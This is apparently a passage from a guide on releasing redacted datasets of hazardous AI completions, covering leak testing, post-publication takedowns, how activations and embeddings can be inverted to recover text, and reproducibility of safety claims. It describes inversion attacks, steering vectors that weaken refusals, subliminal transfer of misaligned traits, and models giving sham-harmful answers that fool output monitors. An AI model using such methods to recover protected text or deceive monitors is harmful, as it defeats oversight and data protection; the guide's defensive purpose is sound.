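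5. **Score by critical detail.** A colleague who holds the originals marks each of the scenario's five slots as recovered, partly recovered or not recovered. The group decides beforehand how close a number has to be. For bread, within 10% would do.

The reviewers don't receive the slot definitions, because the definitions would show them what to look for. If they recover the removed operational detail, their notes will contain it, and the group has to store the notes as carefully as the originals.

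Invented values make better markers than real ones. A reviewer who writes "220 °C" may have found a leak or may already know that it's a common baking temperature. No reviewer would guess 47 minutes and a blue lantern, so one who recovers them must have got them from the release. For the real completions, whose values the group can't choose, the baseline helps separate leaks from prior knowledge.

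The reviewers need testing too. Jeon and colleagues tested their automatic checker on cases with known answers. It missed 1.45% of the facts that were in a text and wrongly reported 2.62% of the facts whose evidence had been removed. The group can test its reviewers in a similar way by deliberately leaving some marker details unredacted in their copy. If it leaves 60 and the reviewers report 54, they catch about 90% of obvious leaks. They probably catch fewer subtle ones, and they may also catch fewer in text about virology, which may be harder to read than text about bread.

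Language models, preferably several, can join the human reviewers, since different models succeed on different records. A model's refusal to guess doesn't count as a pass, because the model may still have found the answer. When Wen and Li instructed models to protect privacy, the model had already retrieved the name in 37% of the responses that withheld it. Wrong guesses are also weak protection, because an attacker with many guesses can often tell which to trust. For the six best configurations, keeping only the answers that the model marked as confident raised the share of correct ones from 18–45% to 89–97%.

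#### What a clean sample proves

The rule of three from the previous section applies here too. If a reviewer finds no leak in 300 records drawn at random from the 2,400, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is about 1%, or 24 records. The rule works because a file with a 1% leak rate would yield 300 clean records only about 5% of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The exact limit is 22 records, because the 300 clean records make up an eighth of the file. If the reviewers catch only 90% of leaks, the limit rises to about 1.1%, or 27 records. If they find one leak in the 300, the limit is about 1.6%, or 38 records.

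Even 24 leaks could be too many, because if they all came from one scenario, they could supply every step of one procedure. The Associated Press reported that Todd Blanche, the US deputy attorney general, put the redaction errors in the Epstein files at about 0.001% of the material, while victims' lawyers said the errors had upended the lives of nearly 100 people. Sampling is also an impractical way to rule out a single bad record, since a reviewer would have to read 2,280 of 2,400 records to be 95% sure of catching one leak. The sample is a check on the people who have already read the whole file and can't replace them.

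A reasonable pass mark for the invented group would have four parts:

- No marker detail survives the script, out of at least 300 planted.
- The reviewers find at least 90% of the deliberate leaks.
- They recover no critical detail beyond their baseline in 300 random records.
- They recover none from any complete set of related records that they read.

These figures are a matter of judgement, and a group that works on pathogens may want stricter ones. If the release fails, the group should fix that kind of error throughout the release, not only in the record where it was found, then run the script again and draw a new sample. Rechecking the same 300 records until none fails would make the 1% bound meaningless.

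A passing result also becomes less reliable over time. Li points out that more interviews will become identifiable as the scientists publish their papers and as models improve. The group can repeat the test when much stronger models appear, but if the data fails then, people will already have downloaded it.

### When a leak turns up after publication

Before publishing, the group should decide who will handle a leak. The repository needs a private address for reports, because a public comment such as "record 0417 still has the temperature" shows every reader where to find the leaked detail.

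When someone reports a problem with a file, the first step is to take the file offline, before anyone debates how serious the problem is. After victims asked for changes, the Justice Department began pulling a document as soon as a victim flagged it, then reviewing it and aiming to repost a redacted version within 24 to 36 hours. That target suits a missed name, but a leaked procedure may need a specialist's review, and keeping the file offline for a month does no harm.

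The next step is to look for the same leak elsewhere. Victims and their lawyers kept supplying nicknames, email addresses and family names that the Justice Department hadn't known about, and NPR reports that staff searched the files again for each one. The group should likewise search all the records and the paper for every wording of the leaked detail. A long, heavily redacted file can still contain a small leak. Inquisitr's *DOJ Removes Over 9,000 Epstein Files After Redaction Errors* quotes the department's letter on a document of more than 80 pages that reviewers had redacted throughout, except for one victim's first name on one page.

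When a group reposts a corrected file, anyone who kept the first version can compare the two and see exactly which words the group considers dangerous. The group can make this harder to see by redacting more widely in the new version, such as by replacing every passage of that type with a summary. It must also remove the old version from the repository's history. A short public notice should say that the group has replaced the file for safety reasons and ask people to delete earlier copies, without naming the record or the detail. If the leak involves a prompt that still works, the group needs to tell the model's developer privately.

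None of these steps retrieves copies that people have already made. The group can ask the hosting site how often the file was downloaded, and write to archives, mirror sites and any users it can identify. It can't reach someone who downloaded the file anonymously, or remove the text from a model already trained on it. Copies also appear quickly. Li reported the problem with the Anthropic interviews one day after their release, and by the third day the Internet Archive had saved the dataset's page. Anthropic left the interviews online and replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard", and clarified the consent terms in the dataset's description. Li reports no further action as of 8 January 2026.

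Removing the file is still worthwhile because it stops casual readers and later automated collection. But the group should plan as if somebody has kept a copy. It should tell its institution and funder what the file contained, and check whether the leaked detail fills a gap in anything else it has published.

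## Handling activations, embeddings and other data people cannot read

The invented group redacted 410 completions and withheld 60, but it also saved the activations its model computed while processing them. Scientists who study how models represent dangerous subjects would like to have these activations, which consist of 240 billion numbers. Nobody could find an oven temperature by reading them, so publishing them may seem harmless even when the text has to stay private.

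Converting dangerous text into activations or embeddings usually doesn't make it safe to publish. Researchers have recovered short texts word for word from the most detailed kind of activation, and parts of texts from more compressed kinds. A research group should protect numerical data as it would the text behind it, unless it has a specific reason to think nobody can recover that text.

### How a vector can hold text

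A model gives each token a number from its vocabulary and uses that number to look up a starting vector. Each layer then updates the vector with information from the vectors of earlier tokens. In "bake it at 220 °C for 35 minutes", the vector for "minutes" comes to carry information about "bake" and "220". The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector, so that vector has to carry any information the prediction depends on, which may come from much earlier in the text.

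A vector also has plenty of room. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a token's number takes at most 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, holds 65,536:

log₂(128,000) ≈ 17

4,096 × 16 = 65,536

65,536 / 17 ≈ 3,855

A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers could store the IDs of about 3,855 tokens at 17 bits each, and a file of per-token activations has a vector for every token at every saved layer. A 500-token completion needs at most 8,500 bits. Even rounded to 4 bits per number, a single vector would hold 16,384 bits, which is enough to store the whole completion.

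The vectors are large enough to hold the text, so their size is no reason to call them safe. They may not contain it, though, since the model may use the space for something else.

### Whether different texts always give different vectors

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that activation vectors practically always preserve the input text. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Their theorem covers decoder-only models, the usual design for chatbots, in which each vector depends only on its own token and the ones before it. It assumes smooth mathematical components, randomly chosen starting parameters, a limit on prompt length and a finite number of ordinary training steps. Under these conditions, the probability that any two different prompts give the same final vector for their last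 token is zero.

To prove this, they take two prompts and find the parameter settings that would give both the same vector. Because the model is a smooth function of its parameters, the set of those settings has no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. Randomly chosen parameters therefore have zero probability of falling in that set. The proof's last step is to show that ordinary training can't compress a region with volume into the set.

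They also searched six models for collisions, meaning pairs of prompts with the same vector. They found none among 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs. For two of the models, they then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. That gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions.

The theorem assumes a model's numbers are infinitely precise, but computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer but excludes some common training shortcuts, such as low-precision updates. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few collisions, mostly in deeper layers. The hardest prompts to tell apart also moved closer together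 as the text got longer.

Another disagreement is mostly about definitions. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) says that typical models are not strictly invertible, because some of their components can turn different inputs into the same output, but that they are invertible if the inputs are restricted. Nikolaou and colleagues make their claim about token sequences, which are also what a research group would have in its files.

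Even if every text has its own vector, finding the text from the vector may be impractical. Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovery from the last vector alone to future work. But a distinctive vector lets readers check their guesses. If a research group redacted a temperature from a completion but published the activations of the original, someone could guess the temperature and use the activations to check the guess.

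### Text recovered from per-token activations

Recovering text is much easier with a vector for every token. Nikolaou and colleagues (ICLR 2026) recovered all 100 of their test texts exactly from one layer of GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model. Each text was 20 tokens long, and about ten of the texts were random tokens. They also recovered all their 10-token test texts exactly from two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights they had compressed to 4 bits.

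Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied the errors that a different method makes on the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using 10-token excerpts from web pages. Their standard setting recovered 66.9% of 450 excerpts exactly, and a wider search recovered 97.5% of 200.

Most of the errors were in common function words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and commas. Słowikowski and Majewski report that names, technical terms and digits were recovered almost perfectly. They attribute this to the model's starting vectors, which are similar for common words and further apart for rarer ones. They count errors by type but give no recovery rate for each type, and common words would produce many errors just because they appear often. Still, a reader who recovers "bake loaf at 220 °C for 35 minutes" can follow the instruction without the missing "the".

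Someone using their method can also tell which reconstructions are correct, because an error measure that doesn't require the original text differed by about ten orders of magnitude between correct and incorrect ones.

The tests have limits. GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, the excerpts were short and in English, and Słowikowski and Majewski tested no defences. Nikolaou and colleagues timed their method on texts of up to 200 tokens, less than half the length of a typical completion in the invented release. Computing time is unlikely to be much of an obstacle. Their program took 0.65 seconds per token on GPT-2 Small, using one graphics card. At that speed, a 500-token completion would take under six minutes, though larger models and longer texts take more time.

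Both methods need the model's weights, but anyone who downloads the activations can usually download the weights too. A university group can generally save activations only from a model that runs on its own machines, and in most cases it downloaded that model from a public site.

Publishing only the deeper layers doesn't offer much protection either. In *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models*, Wan, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tried to recover text from layer 30 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B. Simple methods scored 26 out of 100 on word overlap, but a model trained for the purpose scored 66. It did best on financial text like its training data. Wan and colleagues recovered only part of the text, but a year later Nikolaou and colleagues recovered text exactly, and deep layers took little extra time. The two studies used different models and texts, so they don't measure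 progress precisely, but they show why a failed attempt at inversion is weak evidence that activations are safe.

### Text recovered from embeddings

An embedding represents a whole passage with one vector. Search engines and chatbots use embeddings to find related documents, and a research group might save them to sort completions by topic. In 2023 Morris and colleagues reported recovering 92% of 32-token passages exactly from the embeddings produced by one embedding model. They trained one model to guess the text and another to correct the guess repeatedly.

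Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced that result and got 94%. They used the inversion models that Morris and colleagues had published, so they confirmed the measurement without repeating the training. They also found that success depended heavily on length. With another embedding model and passages cut to 81 tokens, they recovered only 8.1% of the passages exactly, although most of the individual words were right.

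Inversion was also weaker on unfamiliar kinds of text. On several datasets, Seputis and colleagues recovered much less than Morris and colleagues had reported, perhaps because the two studies used different versions of the inversion models or different samples. Even so, one of the two models recovered 36% of easy passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones without having been trained on passwords, while the other recovered none. A product code or a chemical abbreviation may likewise be recoverable from an embedding even if it means little in ordinary English.

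In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained inversion models for newer commercial embeddings from OpenAI and Mistral and for GTR-base, an older open model. They tested 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows how many they recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
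|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The 47.4% figure is for questions about health, not patient records. Many of the questions may have begun with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which are easy to guess. Elaasar and Lopes didn't run the method with shuffled embeddings, which would have shown how much it could guess without the right vector. With 800 texts, sampling error alone is about 3.5 percentage points either way. They also trained each inversion model only once, so another run might give different figures.

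They also didn't measure whether quantities or names survived in the reconstructions that weren't exact matches. For the invented group, this survival matters more than the exact-match rate, because a reconstruction that changes "put the loaf in" to "place the bread in" is counted as a failure in the table even if it keeps 220 °C.

An embedding of a full 500-token completion is probably much harder to invert than an embedding of one of these short texts. But many programs split documents into sentences or short passages before computing embeddings. If the group did this, its file contains a separate vector for each short text.

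Keeping the name of the embedding model secret would help somewhat. Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, assumed that an attacker couldn't use the original embedding model but had 8,000 texts with their embeddings. They built a substitute model and recovered rough versions of other texts. For OpenAI embeddings of question-and-answer passages, the recovered texts scored 0.22 out of 1 for word overlap with the originals, compared with 0.14 for an earlier method. From embeddings of clinical notes, they identified attributes such as age, sex and disease with 80% to 99% accuracy.

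A partly redacted release can supply this kind of data. The invented group publishes 1,930 completions unchanged. If it also publishes embeddings for all 2,400, readers get 1,930 matched pairs of text and embeddings to learn from. Huang and colleagues got worse results with 500 pairs than with 8,000, but they still got some useful results with 500.

### Averages, caches, gradients and probes

Some groups average a passage's per-token activations into one vector, which shrinks the file and discards the tokens' explicit order. Some information about order remains, because each token's activations contain information about the tokens before it.

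*How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer, 2026) tested how well DNA sequences could be reconstructed from the averaged embeddings of three DNA models. A score of 1 meant the reconstruction was identical to the original. For Nucleotide Transformer v2, the score fell from 0.98 for sequences of 10 letters to 0.68 for sequences of 100. For DNABERT-2, the scores were lower, at 0.56 to 0.51. These scores don't carry over to English because DNA has only four letters, so even a random guess gets many of them right.

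Partial recovery from many records was still enough to identify a person. When Kreuer and colleagues knew the positions of the DNA fragments, they could pick the right person from a panel 99% of the time, using fragments from 32 places in the genome for two of the models and 256 for the third. Similarly, ten completions to the same prompt could each reveal part of one procedure to a reader.

A research folder can also contain attention caches, output probabilities and gradients. An attention cache stores intermediate results for each token so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Output probabilities are the model's estimates of how likely each possible next token is, and logs often print the tokens beside them in plain text. Gradients describe how a training example would change a model's weights.

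A probe is a small classifier that estimates some property of a text from a model's activations, such as whether the text describes a crime. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, moved safety probes from a Qwen model to a Mistral model without labelled examples for the Mistral model. They also cite earlier work that moved steering vectors between models of different sizes in the same family. So a probe or steering vector may be useful to someone who doesn't have the original model.

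Fine-tuned weights can also be a problem, because a model trained further on harmful completions may repeat them or write new ones. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word.

| Data | What it can reveal | Does a reader need the source model? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
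| Token numbers | The full text | Only its vocabulary, which is often public | Certain, because the numbers are the text in another notation |
| Per-token activations | The full text, including the prompt | Yes, for exact recovery | Strong for short texts; less testing on long ones |
| Averaged activations | Much of a short passage, and less of a long one | Kreuer and colleagues needed to know the model, layer and averaging method | Moderate, and based on DNA |
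| Embeddings | Some short texts exactly; the topic and some facts of others | Usually, though Huang and colleagues recovered rough text without it | Strong for short texts, weaker for long or unfamiliar ones |
| Output probabilities | The prompt, and the completion if the log prints its tokens | Not if the tokens are in the log | Certain for printed tokens; earlier studies recovered prompts approximately from the numbers |
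| Attention caches | Probably as much as per-token activations | Yes | Indirect: Nikolaou and colleagues mention leaked caches but tested activations |
| Gradients | Text from the training examples | Yes | Moderate: Słowikowski and Majewski cite three earlier methods |
| Probes | Which property the model represents, and probably little text | To use it directly; Lee and Kondor moved probes to another model | Good for transfer; text recovery untested |
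| Steering vectors | How to change a behaviour, possibly including refusals | Usually, though some carry over to related models | Some for transfer; text recovery untested |
| Weights fine-tuned on harmful completions | Memorised passages and an ability to write similar ones | Only if the group publishes the changes without the full model | Strong that models memorise text; the amount varies |

A probe trained on thousands of completions probably holds little of any one text. A steering vector needs more care, because some people calculate it by subtracting one passage's activations from another's. If they use only a single pair of passages, the result is close to raw activations. A steering vector that makes a model refuse less is dangerous even if no one can recover text from it.

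### Harmless-looking data can pass on a model's traits

A dataset can affect a model trained on it even if nobody can find anything harmful in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on what was left. The training raised how often the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60% of the time.

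They found a similar effect with a more worrying trait. They had a model trained to behave badly write lists of numbers, then removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A copy of the original model trained on the filtered lists sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models started from different weights, which suggests that the numbers carry a pattern specific to one model rather than a message any model could pick up. The experiment also passed on tendencies rather than facts or instructions, so it doesn't show that harmless numbers could teach a model a dangerous procedure.

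The risk that harmless-looking data will make another model less safe matters most to groups that deliberately make unsafe models. Suppose a group fine-tunes a model to answer every dangerous question, then has it write 10,000 bread recipes as test data. Someone who trains the same base model on those recipes might make it less safe. The group should use an ordinary model to write substitute data, and the repository should name the model that generated each file so that others can avoid training a related model on its outputs.

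### Choosing a treatment

By default, activations and embeddings are restricted in the same way as the text they were computed from. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving embeddings the same access controls and deletion rules as their source text. Słowikowski and Majewski recommend treating last-layer activations as equally sensitive. So if a completion is severe enough that only approved researchers can have it, its activations go to the same people under the same agreement. The same applies to withheld prompts, because activation files usually include vectors for the prompt as well as the completion.

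Deleting only the vectors for the redacted words doesn't work. In "bake it at 220 °C for 35 minutes", the model computed the vectors for "for" and "minutes" after it had processed "220", so they may still contain the temperature. In a decoder-only model, the vectors before "220" don't depend on it, so the group can publish the vectors before the first removed detail if the prompt and all the earlier text are public. Some embedding models use text on both sides of each token, so publishing even the earlier per-token vectors from those models isn't safe.

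#### Harmless substitutes

The group can run harmless text through the same model and publish the resulting activations. Bread recipes are suitable if the group wants text with the same mix of quantities, materials and steps as the dangerous text. Other scientists can then check that the analysis code works and see the format of the data, but they can't use these activations to confirm a finding about dangerous text.

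The group could also run the redacted completions through the model and publish the resulting activations. If the model is public, these add nothing that readers couldn't compute from the public text. However, the model processes "[QUANTITY]" differently from a real number, so a probe may behave differently on the two versions. The group should label these files as computed from redacted text.

#### Scores and averages

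If the paper's main claim is that a probe detects dangerous completions, readers may need only the probe's scores. A score between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it holds less than 7 bits, which is too little for any method to recover a 500-token recipe. The scores can still help people find the most detailed completions if they get the text, and the group should consider that before publishing record numbers beside the scores.

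Scores for each token are harder to assess. Five hundred 16-bit scores hold 8,000 bits. Listing any 500 tokens takes 8,500 bits, but predictable English probably takes fewer than 8,000, so the file is no longer too small to contain the text. That doesn't mean anyone could recover the text from the scores.

An average over hundreds of completions on different subjects is safer than an average over the tokens of one. The group should avoid publishing overlapping averages, though. If A₁₀ is the average of ten records and A₉ is the average after one is left out, simple subtraction gives the vector of the missing record:

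(10 × A₁₀) − (9 × A₉) = missing vector

Dropping one bad record from a table and publishing the corrected average beside the old one would expose that record in just this way.

#### Noise and rounding

Adding random noise to the vectors or rounding them can make inversion harder while leaving the data useful for some purposes. Seputis and colleagues rounded embeddings to 8 bits and measured how well they could still recover the text and how well the embeddings worked for search. They scored recovery with BLEU, which measures matching word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100.

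| Dataset | Recovery before | Recovery after | Search quality before | Search quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments (ArguAna) | 59.1 | 19.0 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| Finance questions (FiQA) | 38.5 | 16.0 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Nutrition and medicine (NFCorpus) | 63.1 | 20.7 | 0.246 | 0.245 |
| Quora questions | 35.9 | 27.3 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 56.6 | 24.2 | 0.261 | 0.256 |

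Rounding the embeddings greatly reduced how much text could be recovered on four of the datasets and barely worsened search results. But Seputis and colleagues used inversion models that Morris and colleagues had trained on unrounded embeddings, and someone who trained a new model on rounded embeddings might recover more. The recovery scores also don't measure whether the words that could still be recovered were the important ones.

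Noise is less likely to protect per-token activations. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that exact recovery still works as long as the error in each vector is less than half the distance to the nearest alternative. A small amount of noise may therefore give no protection, and a larger amount may spoil the research. Von Strauss found no collisions after 8-bit rounding, which is another reason not to rely on noise here.

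Repeated records make added noise even less effective. The activations for a prompt's own tokens are the same in all ten of its runs, apart from small rounding differences. If the group adds fresh noise to each copy, a reader can average the ten copies and reduce the noise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The group should add the noise once and use the same noisy vectors in every run, or publish only one copy.

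A group that chooses to add noise to its vectors needs to measure what people can still recover. It can reuse the bread records with invented details, such as the 47 minutes and the blue lantern, and ask a colleague to recover those details from three versions of the records' vectors: untreated, treated, and shuffled so that each vector belongs to the wrong record. The untreated version shows whether the colleague's method works, and the shuffled one shows how much is guesswork. The colleague should know exactly how the group added the noise and be free to adapt the method to it. The group should count recovered details, not just matching words. A group that lacks the skills to run this test shouldn't publish treated vectors as safe.

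#### Code instead of data

The group can often leave out the activations and publish the code that computes them. Approved researchers who receive the completions can then run the code. At 16 bits each, the invented group's 240 billion activation values take up 480 gigabytes, while the text of all 2,400 completions takes up about 5 megabytes. Sending the text and a script is much easier, and it leaves one sensitive file to protect instead of two.

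For others to reproduce the activations, the group has to record the exact model version, layer, numerical precision and software. Rounding will still cause slightly different values on different machines. The group can publish its activations for a few harmless texts, such as bread recipes, and state how large a difference it considers normal, so that others can check their setup before they apply for the dangerous text. If the group fine-tuned the model on harmful completions, approved users will also need the weights, which need at least as much protection as the text.

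This is the best option for most groups because it gives approved researchers everything they need to repeat the work, and the public copy contains no vectors from dangerous text.

### What earlier releases have done

Some well-known releases in this field included both activations and the text. In 2023 OpenAI released data on the 307,200 neurons it studied in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The data included short passages of text with a neuron's activation for each token, because readers needed both to judge what made the neuron respond.

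For *Gemma Scope* in 2024, Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations from its Gemma 2 models. It used them to train sparse autoencoders, which break activations into parts that are easier to interpret. Google DeepMind published the trained autoencoders, which other people can apply to activations they compute themselves.

Neither project dealt with hazardous completions, so they are weak precedents for safety, but they show that useful research on activations can take different forms. A group whose text is harmless can follow OpenAI's example, while one with dangerous text could publish a trained tool, such as an autoencoder, instead of the data behind it. The group would have to check the tool first. Many people display an autoencoder's features beside the passages that activate them most strongly, and those may be the passages the group removed.

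Inversion researchers have also had to decide what to release. Nikolaou and colleagues published their recovery program. Elaasar and Lopes published their training and evaluation code but kept the trained inversion models private, although the code lets anyone with enough computing power train new ones. A group that trains an inversion model to test its own data should keep that model private, because it would work on the vectors the group is trying to protect.

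## Working out what others can still reproduce

Whenever the invented group replaces a passage with [STEPS] or leaves out a file, other scientists lose some ability to check its paper. How much they lose depends on what they want to do, which could be any of four things:

- recompute the statistics, such as the share of completions at L2 or above
- rerun the scoring, by applying the same grader or a different one to the same completions
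- rerun the model on the same prompts
- dispute whether an answer was dangerous at all

| What the group publishes | Recompute the statistics | Rerun the scoring | Rerun the model | Dispute the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompts and completions | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the same version is available | Yes |
| Full prompts, completions with placeholders, labels | Yes | Partly | Yes, while the same version is available | Only from the words that remain |
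| Summaries of the completions, labels, no prompts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Labels only, one row per completion | Yes | No | No | No |
| Averages and charts | Only the arithmetic | No | No | No |

The "partly" in the second row depends on the grader. The grader in BioDisclose, the biology benchmark, searches a response for details such as quantities, materials and ordered steps. If a placeholder has replaced "220 °C", the grader may find no temperature and give the response a lower level. The group can adapt its grader to count each placeholder as the detail it replaced, then report how often the labels for the redacted responses match the original labels. If they nearly always match, other people can use the redacted file to test different scoring rules.

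Rerunning a commercial model is difficult even with the full prompts. Zhu and colleagues logged the exact model identifiers, dates and settings for BioDisclose, but they can't keep a hosted model from changing. They ask anyone who gets different results later to consider whether the procedure failed or the model changed. Their three levels of reproducibility cover the benchmark's design and scoring, its statistics, and the behaviour of the models, but not whether the answers were dangerous.

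### Recomputing one model's result

Readers can do a lot with BioDisclose's published counts without seeing any of the responses. Zhu and colleagues gave 480 prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and their grader placed 103 of the responses at L2 or above.

103 / 480 ≈ 21.5%

OpenAI's filters had blocked 93 of the requests, so those prompts got no answer. Zhu and colleagues count a blocked request as L0, because the user learns nothing from it. A reader who wants to know how the model behaved when it did respond can leave the blocked requests out:

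480 − 93 = 387

103 / 387 ≈ 26.6%

The first rate covers the whole service, and the second covers only the responses that got past the filters. By either rate, GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed more than Claude Sonnet 5 (9.2%) and less than Gemini 3.1 Pro (36.7%). Readers can calculate the second rate only if the published data distinguish blocks from refusals. They can't do so if the invented group's file labels both "L0".

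Readers can also use the counts to check for errors. The counts for the four prompt styles (24, 33, 19 and 27) and for the six subjects (0, 11, 5, 15, 35 and 37) both add up to the full 103 responses. A lost record or a typing error would probably have made one of the totals wrong.

Scenario codes such as C1-S1 are worth publishing too. They contain no dangerous detail, and readers need them to see which labels belong to the same scenario when reproducing the confidence interval for the 21.5% rate. Because the 20 prompts for each scenario are related, Zhu and colleagues resampled whole scenarios and got a 95% interval of 13.8% to 29.6%. Treating all 480 prompts as independent would give about 18% to 25%, which is less than half as wide.

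Readers can't tell from the labels whether the 103 responses were correct or whether the grader graded GPT-5.6 Sol fairly. At the false-alarm rate found in the 250 responses that people also graded, about 15 of the 103 would be mistakes, but the number for this model could be quite different. With the human and automatic labels for those 250 responses, a reader could roughly estimate the grader's errors for each model. The estimates would be rough because each model would have only about 50 responses, if the sample was evenly split.

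### When a company says it can't check

Disputes about danger are harder to settle. In early 2026, TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* described an app built by CivAI, a non-profit that demonstrates AI risks to policymakers. Its journalist watched two older models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produce what looked like detailed instructions for making dangerous pathogens. CivAI kept the app private but showed it about two dozen times to lawmakers' offices, congressional committees and security officials.

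Google replied that it could not verify the research's accuracy because it was unable to review the research, and that an expert needed to assess the prompts and responses. CivAI's co-founder Siddharth Hiregowdara said that independent experts in biology and virology had done so and found the steps "by and large correct".

Both statements may be true, but a reader of TIME can't check them, because the experts are unnamed and the text is private. There was a good reason to keep the text from the public, but that reason applies much less to Google, whose model wrote some of it. With the prompts and responses, Google's own specialists could have said which steps they thought were wrong.

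Even experts who have the text may be answering different questions. TIME reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below Anthropic's danger threshold in trials of how much a model could help a novice. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* examined three models, including a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged their guidance on a virology task accurate, and concluded that such models could already guide motivated users. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because accurate guidance can still be of little help to a novice.

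In April 2026, Dance's New York Times article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* described scientists who had obtained dangerous advice from chatbots. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, wouldn't name the pathogen or the company involved. Kevin Esvelt of MIT shared some of his conversations but withheld others that he thought too dangerous. Anthropic responded that plausible-sounding text is very different from what someone would need to act.

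It's hard to tell what OpenAI was denying. Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* presents its reply, that this would not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm", as a comment on expert stress tests in general. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* says the reply was about one example. The invented group can avoid this confusion by numbering its records and sending the developer the full text under the same numbers. The developer can then publicly dispute record 0417 without revealing its contents.

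Contacting companies early can get a more useful response. TIME's *Exclusive: AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that the researchers behind the Virology Capabilities Test sent their results to the major AI companies months before publication. xAI published a plan to add virology safeguards, OpenAI said it had added biological protections to its new models, and Anthropic included results from the test in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. These responses don't show that any company checked the individual answers, but none of the three said it was unable to assess the work.

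### Making smaller claims when evidence is missing

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that secrecy is weakening safety science. They write that in most of machine learning, the more an empirical claim matters, the more evidence its authors must disclose. Someone who reports a new record in image recognition usually publishes the code, the model and a fixed set of test images, whereas a company that says its model gives no worrying help with biological weapons may publish only a paragraph of prose. They call this reversal the "evidential inversion".

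They rank the claims by importance using their own judgement, and they don't measure a correlation. They cite a 2025 index of company transparency in which the average score was 40 out of 100 and no major developer adequately reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. The index measures openness in general, so it supports the inversion only indirectly.

A more direct argument is that measurements based only on labels can be wrong. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Panfilov and colleagues on "strategic dishonesty", in which models respond to dangerous requests with answers that look harmful but don't really help. These answers fooled every output monitor in the experiment. Someone with only the labels would count such an answer as a dangerous disclosure, while a specialist who read it might not.

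They propose that NeurIPS should ask authors to list each safety claim and assign it to one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What they may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or a stand-in, and model version | Whatever the results ordinarily support |
| 2. Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Everything to a confidential panel or approved auditors; a summary and a reason for the redactions to the public | A strong claim with stated limits |
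| 3. Restricted | Even confidential review isn't feasible | The claim and the reasons nobody else can see the evidence | Context or description only |

An author can mention a tier 3 result but can't use it to show that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release. A paper whose main finding depends on tier 3 evidence would be unsuitable for NeurIPS as an empirical safety paper.

The invented group could apply this rule to its own abstract. It put placeholders in 410 completions and withheld 60, so it might want to write that the model "gave dangerous detail in 470 of 2,400 completions". That is a fair tier 2 claim if outside specialists have read the originals and agree. If nobody outside the group can read them, the group should write that "our graders marked 470 completions as containing operational detail" and draw no conclusion about what an attacker could do. The same rule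 would apply to CivAI, since alarming claims need evidence as much as reassuring ones do.

It's less clear which papers the proposal covers. One rule exempts purely descriptive numbers that authors don't use to argue that a model is safe or ready for release. Another covers any paper that reports testing whether a model helps with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, whatever the result. A university group that publishes only disclosure rates could argue either that its paper is covered or that it's exempt.

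#### Objections to the proposal

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections, the most obvious being that dangerous evidence can't be released. They agree, but point out that tiers 2 and 3 don't require releasing it. Medical ethics boards already review private patient data without publishing it.

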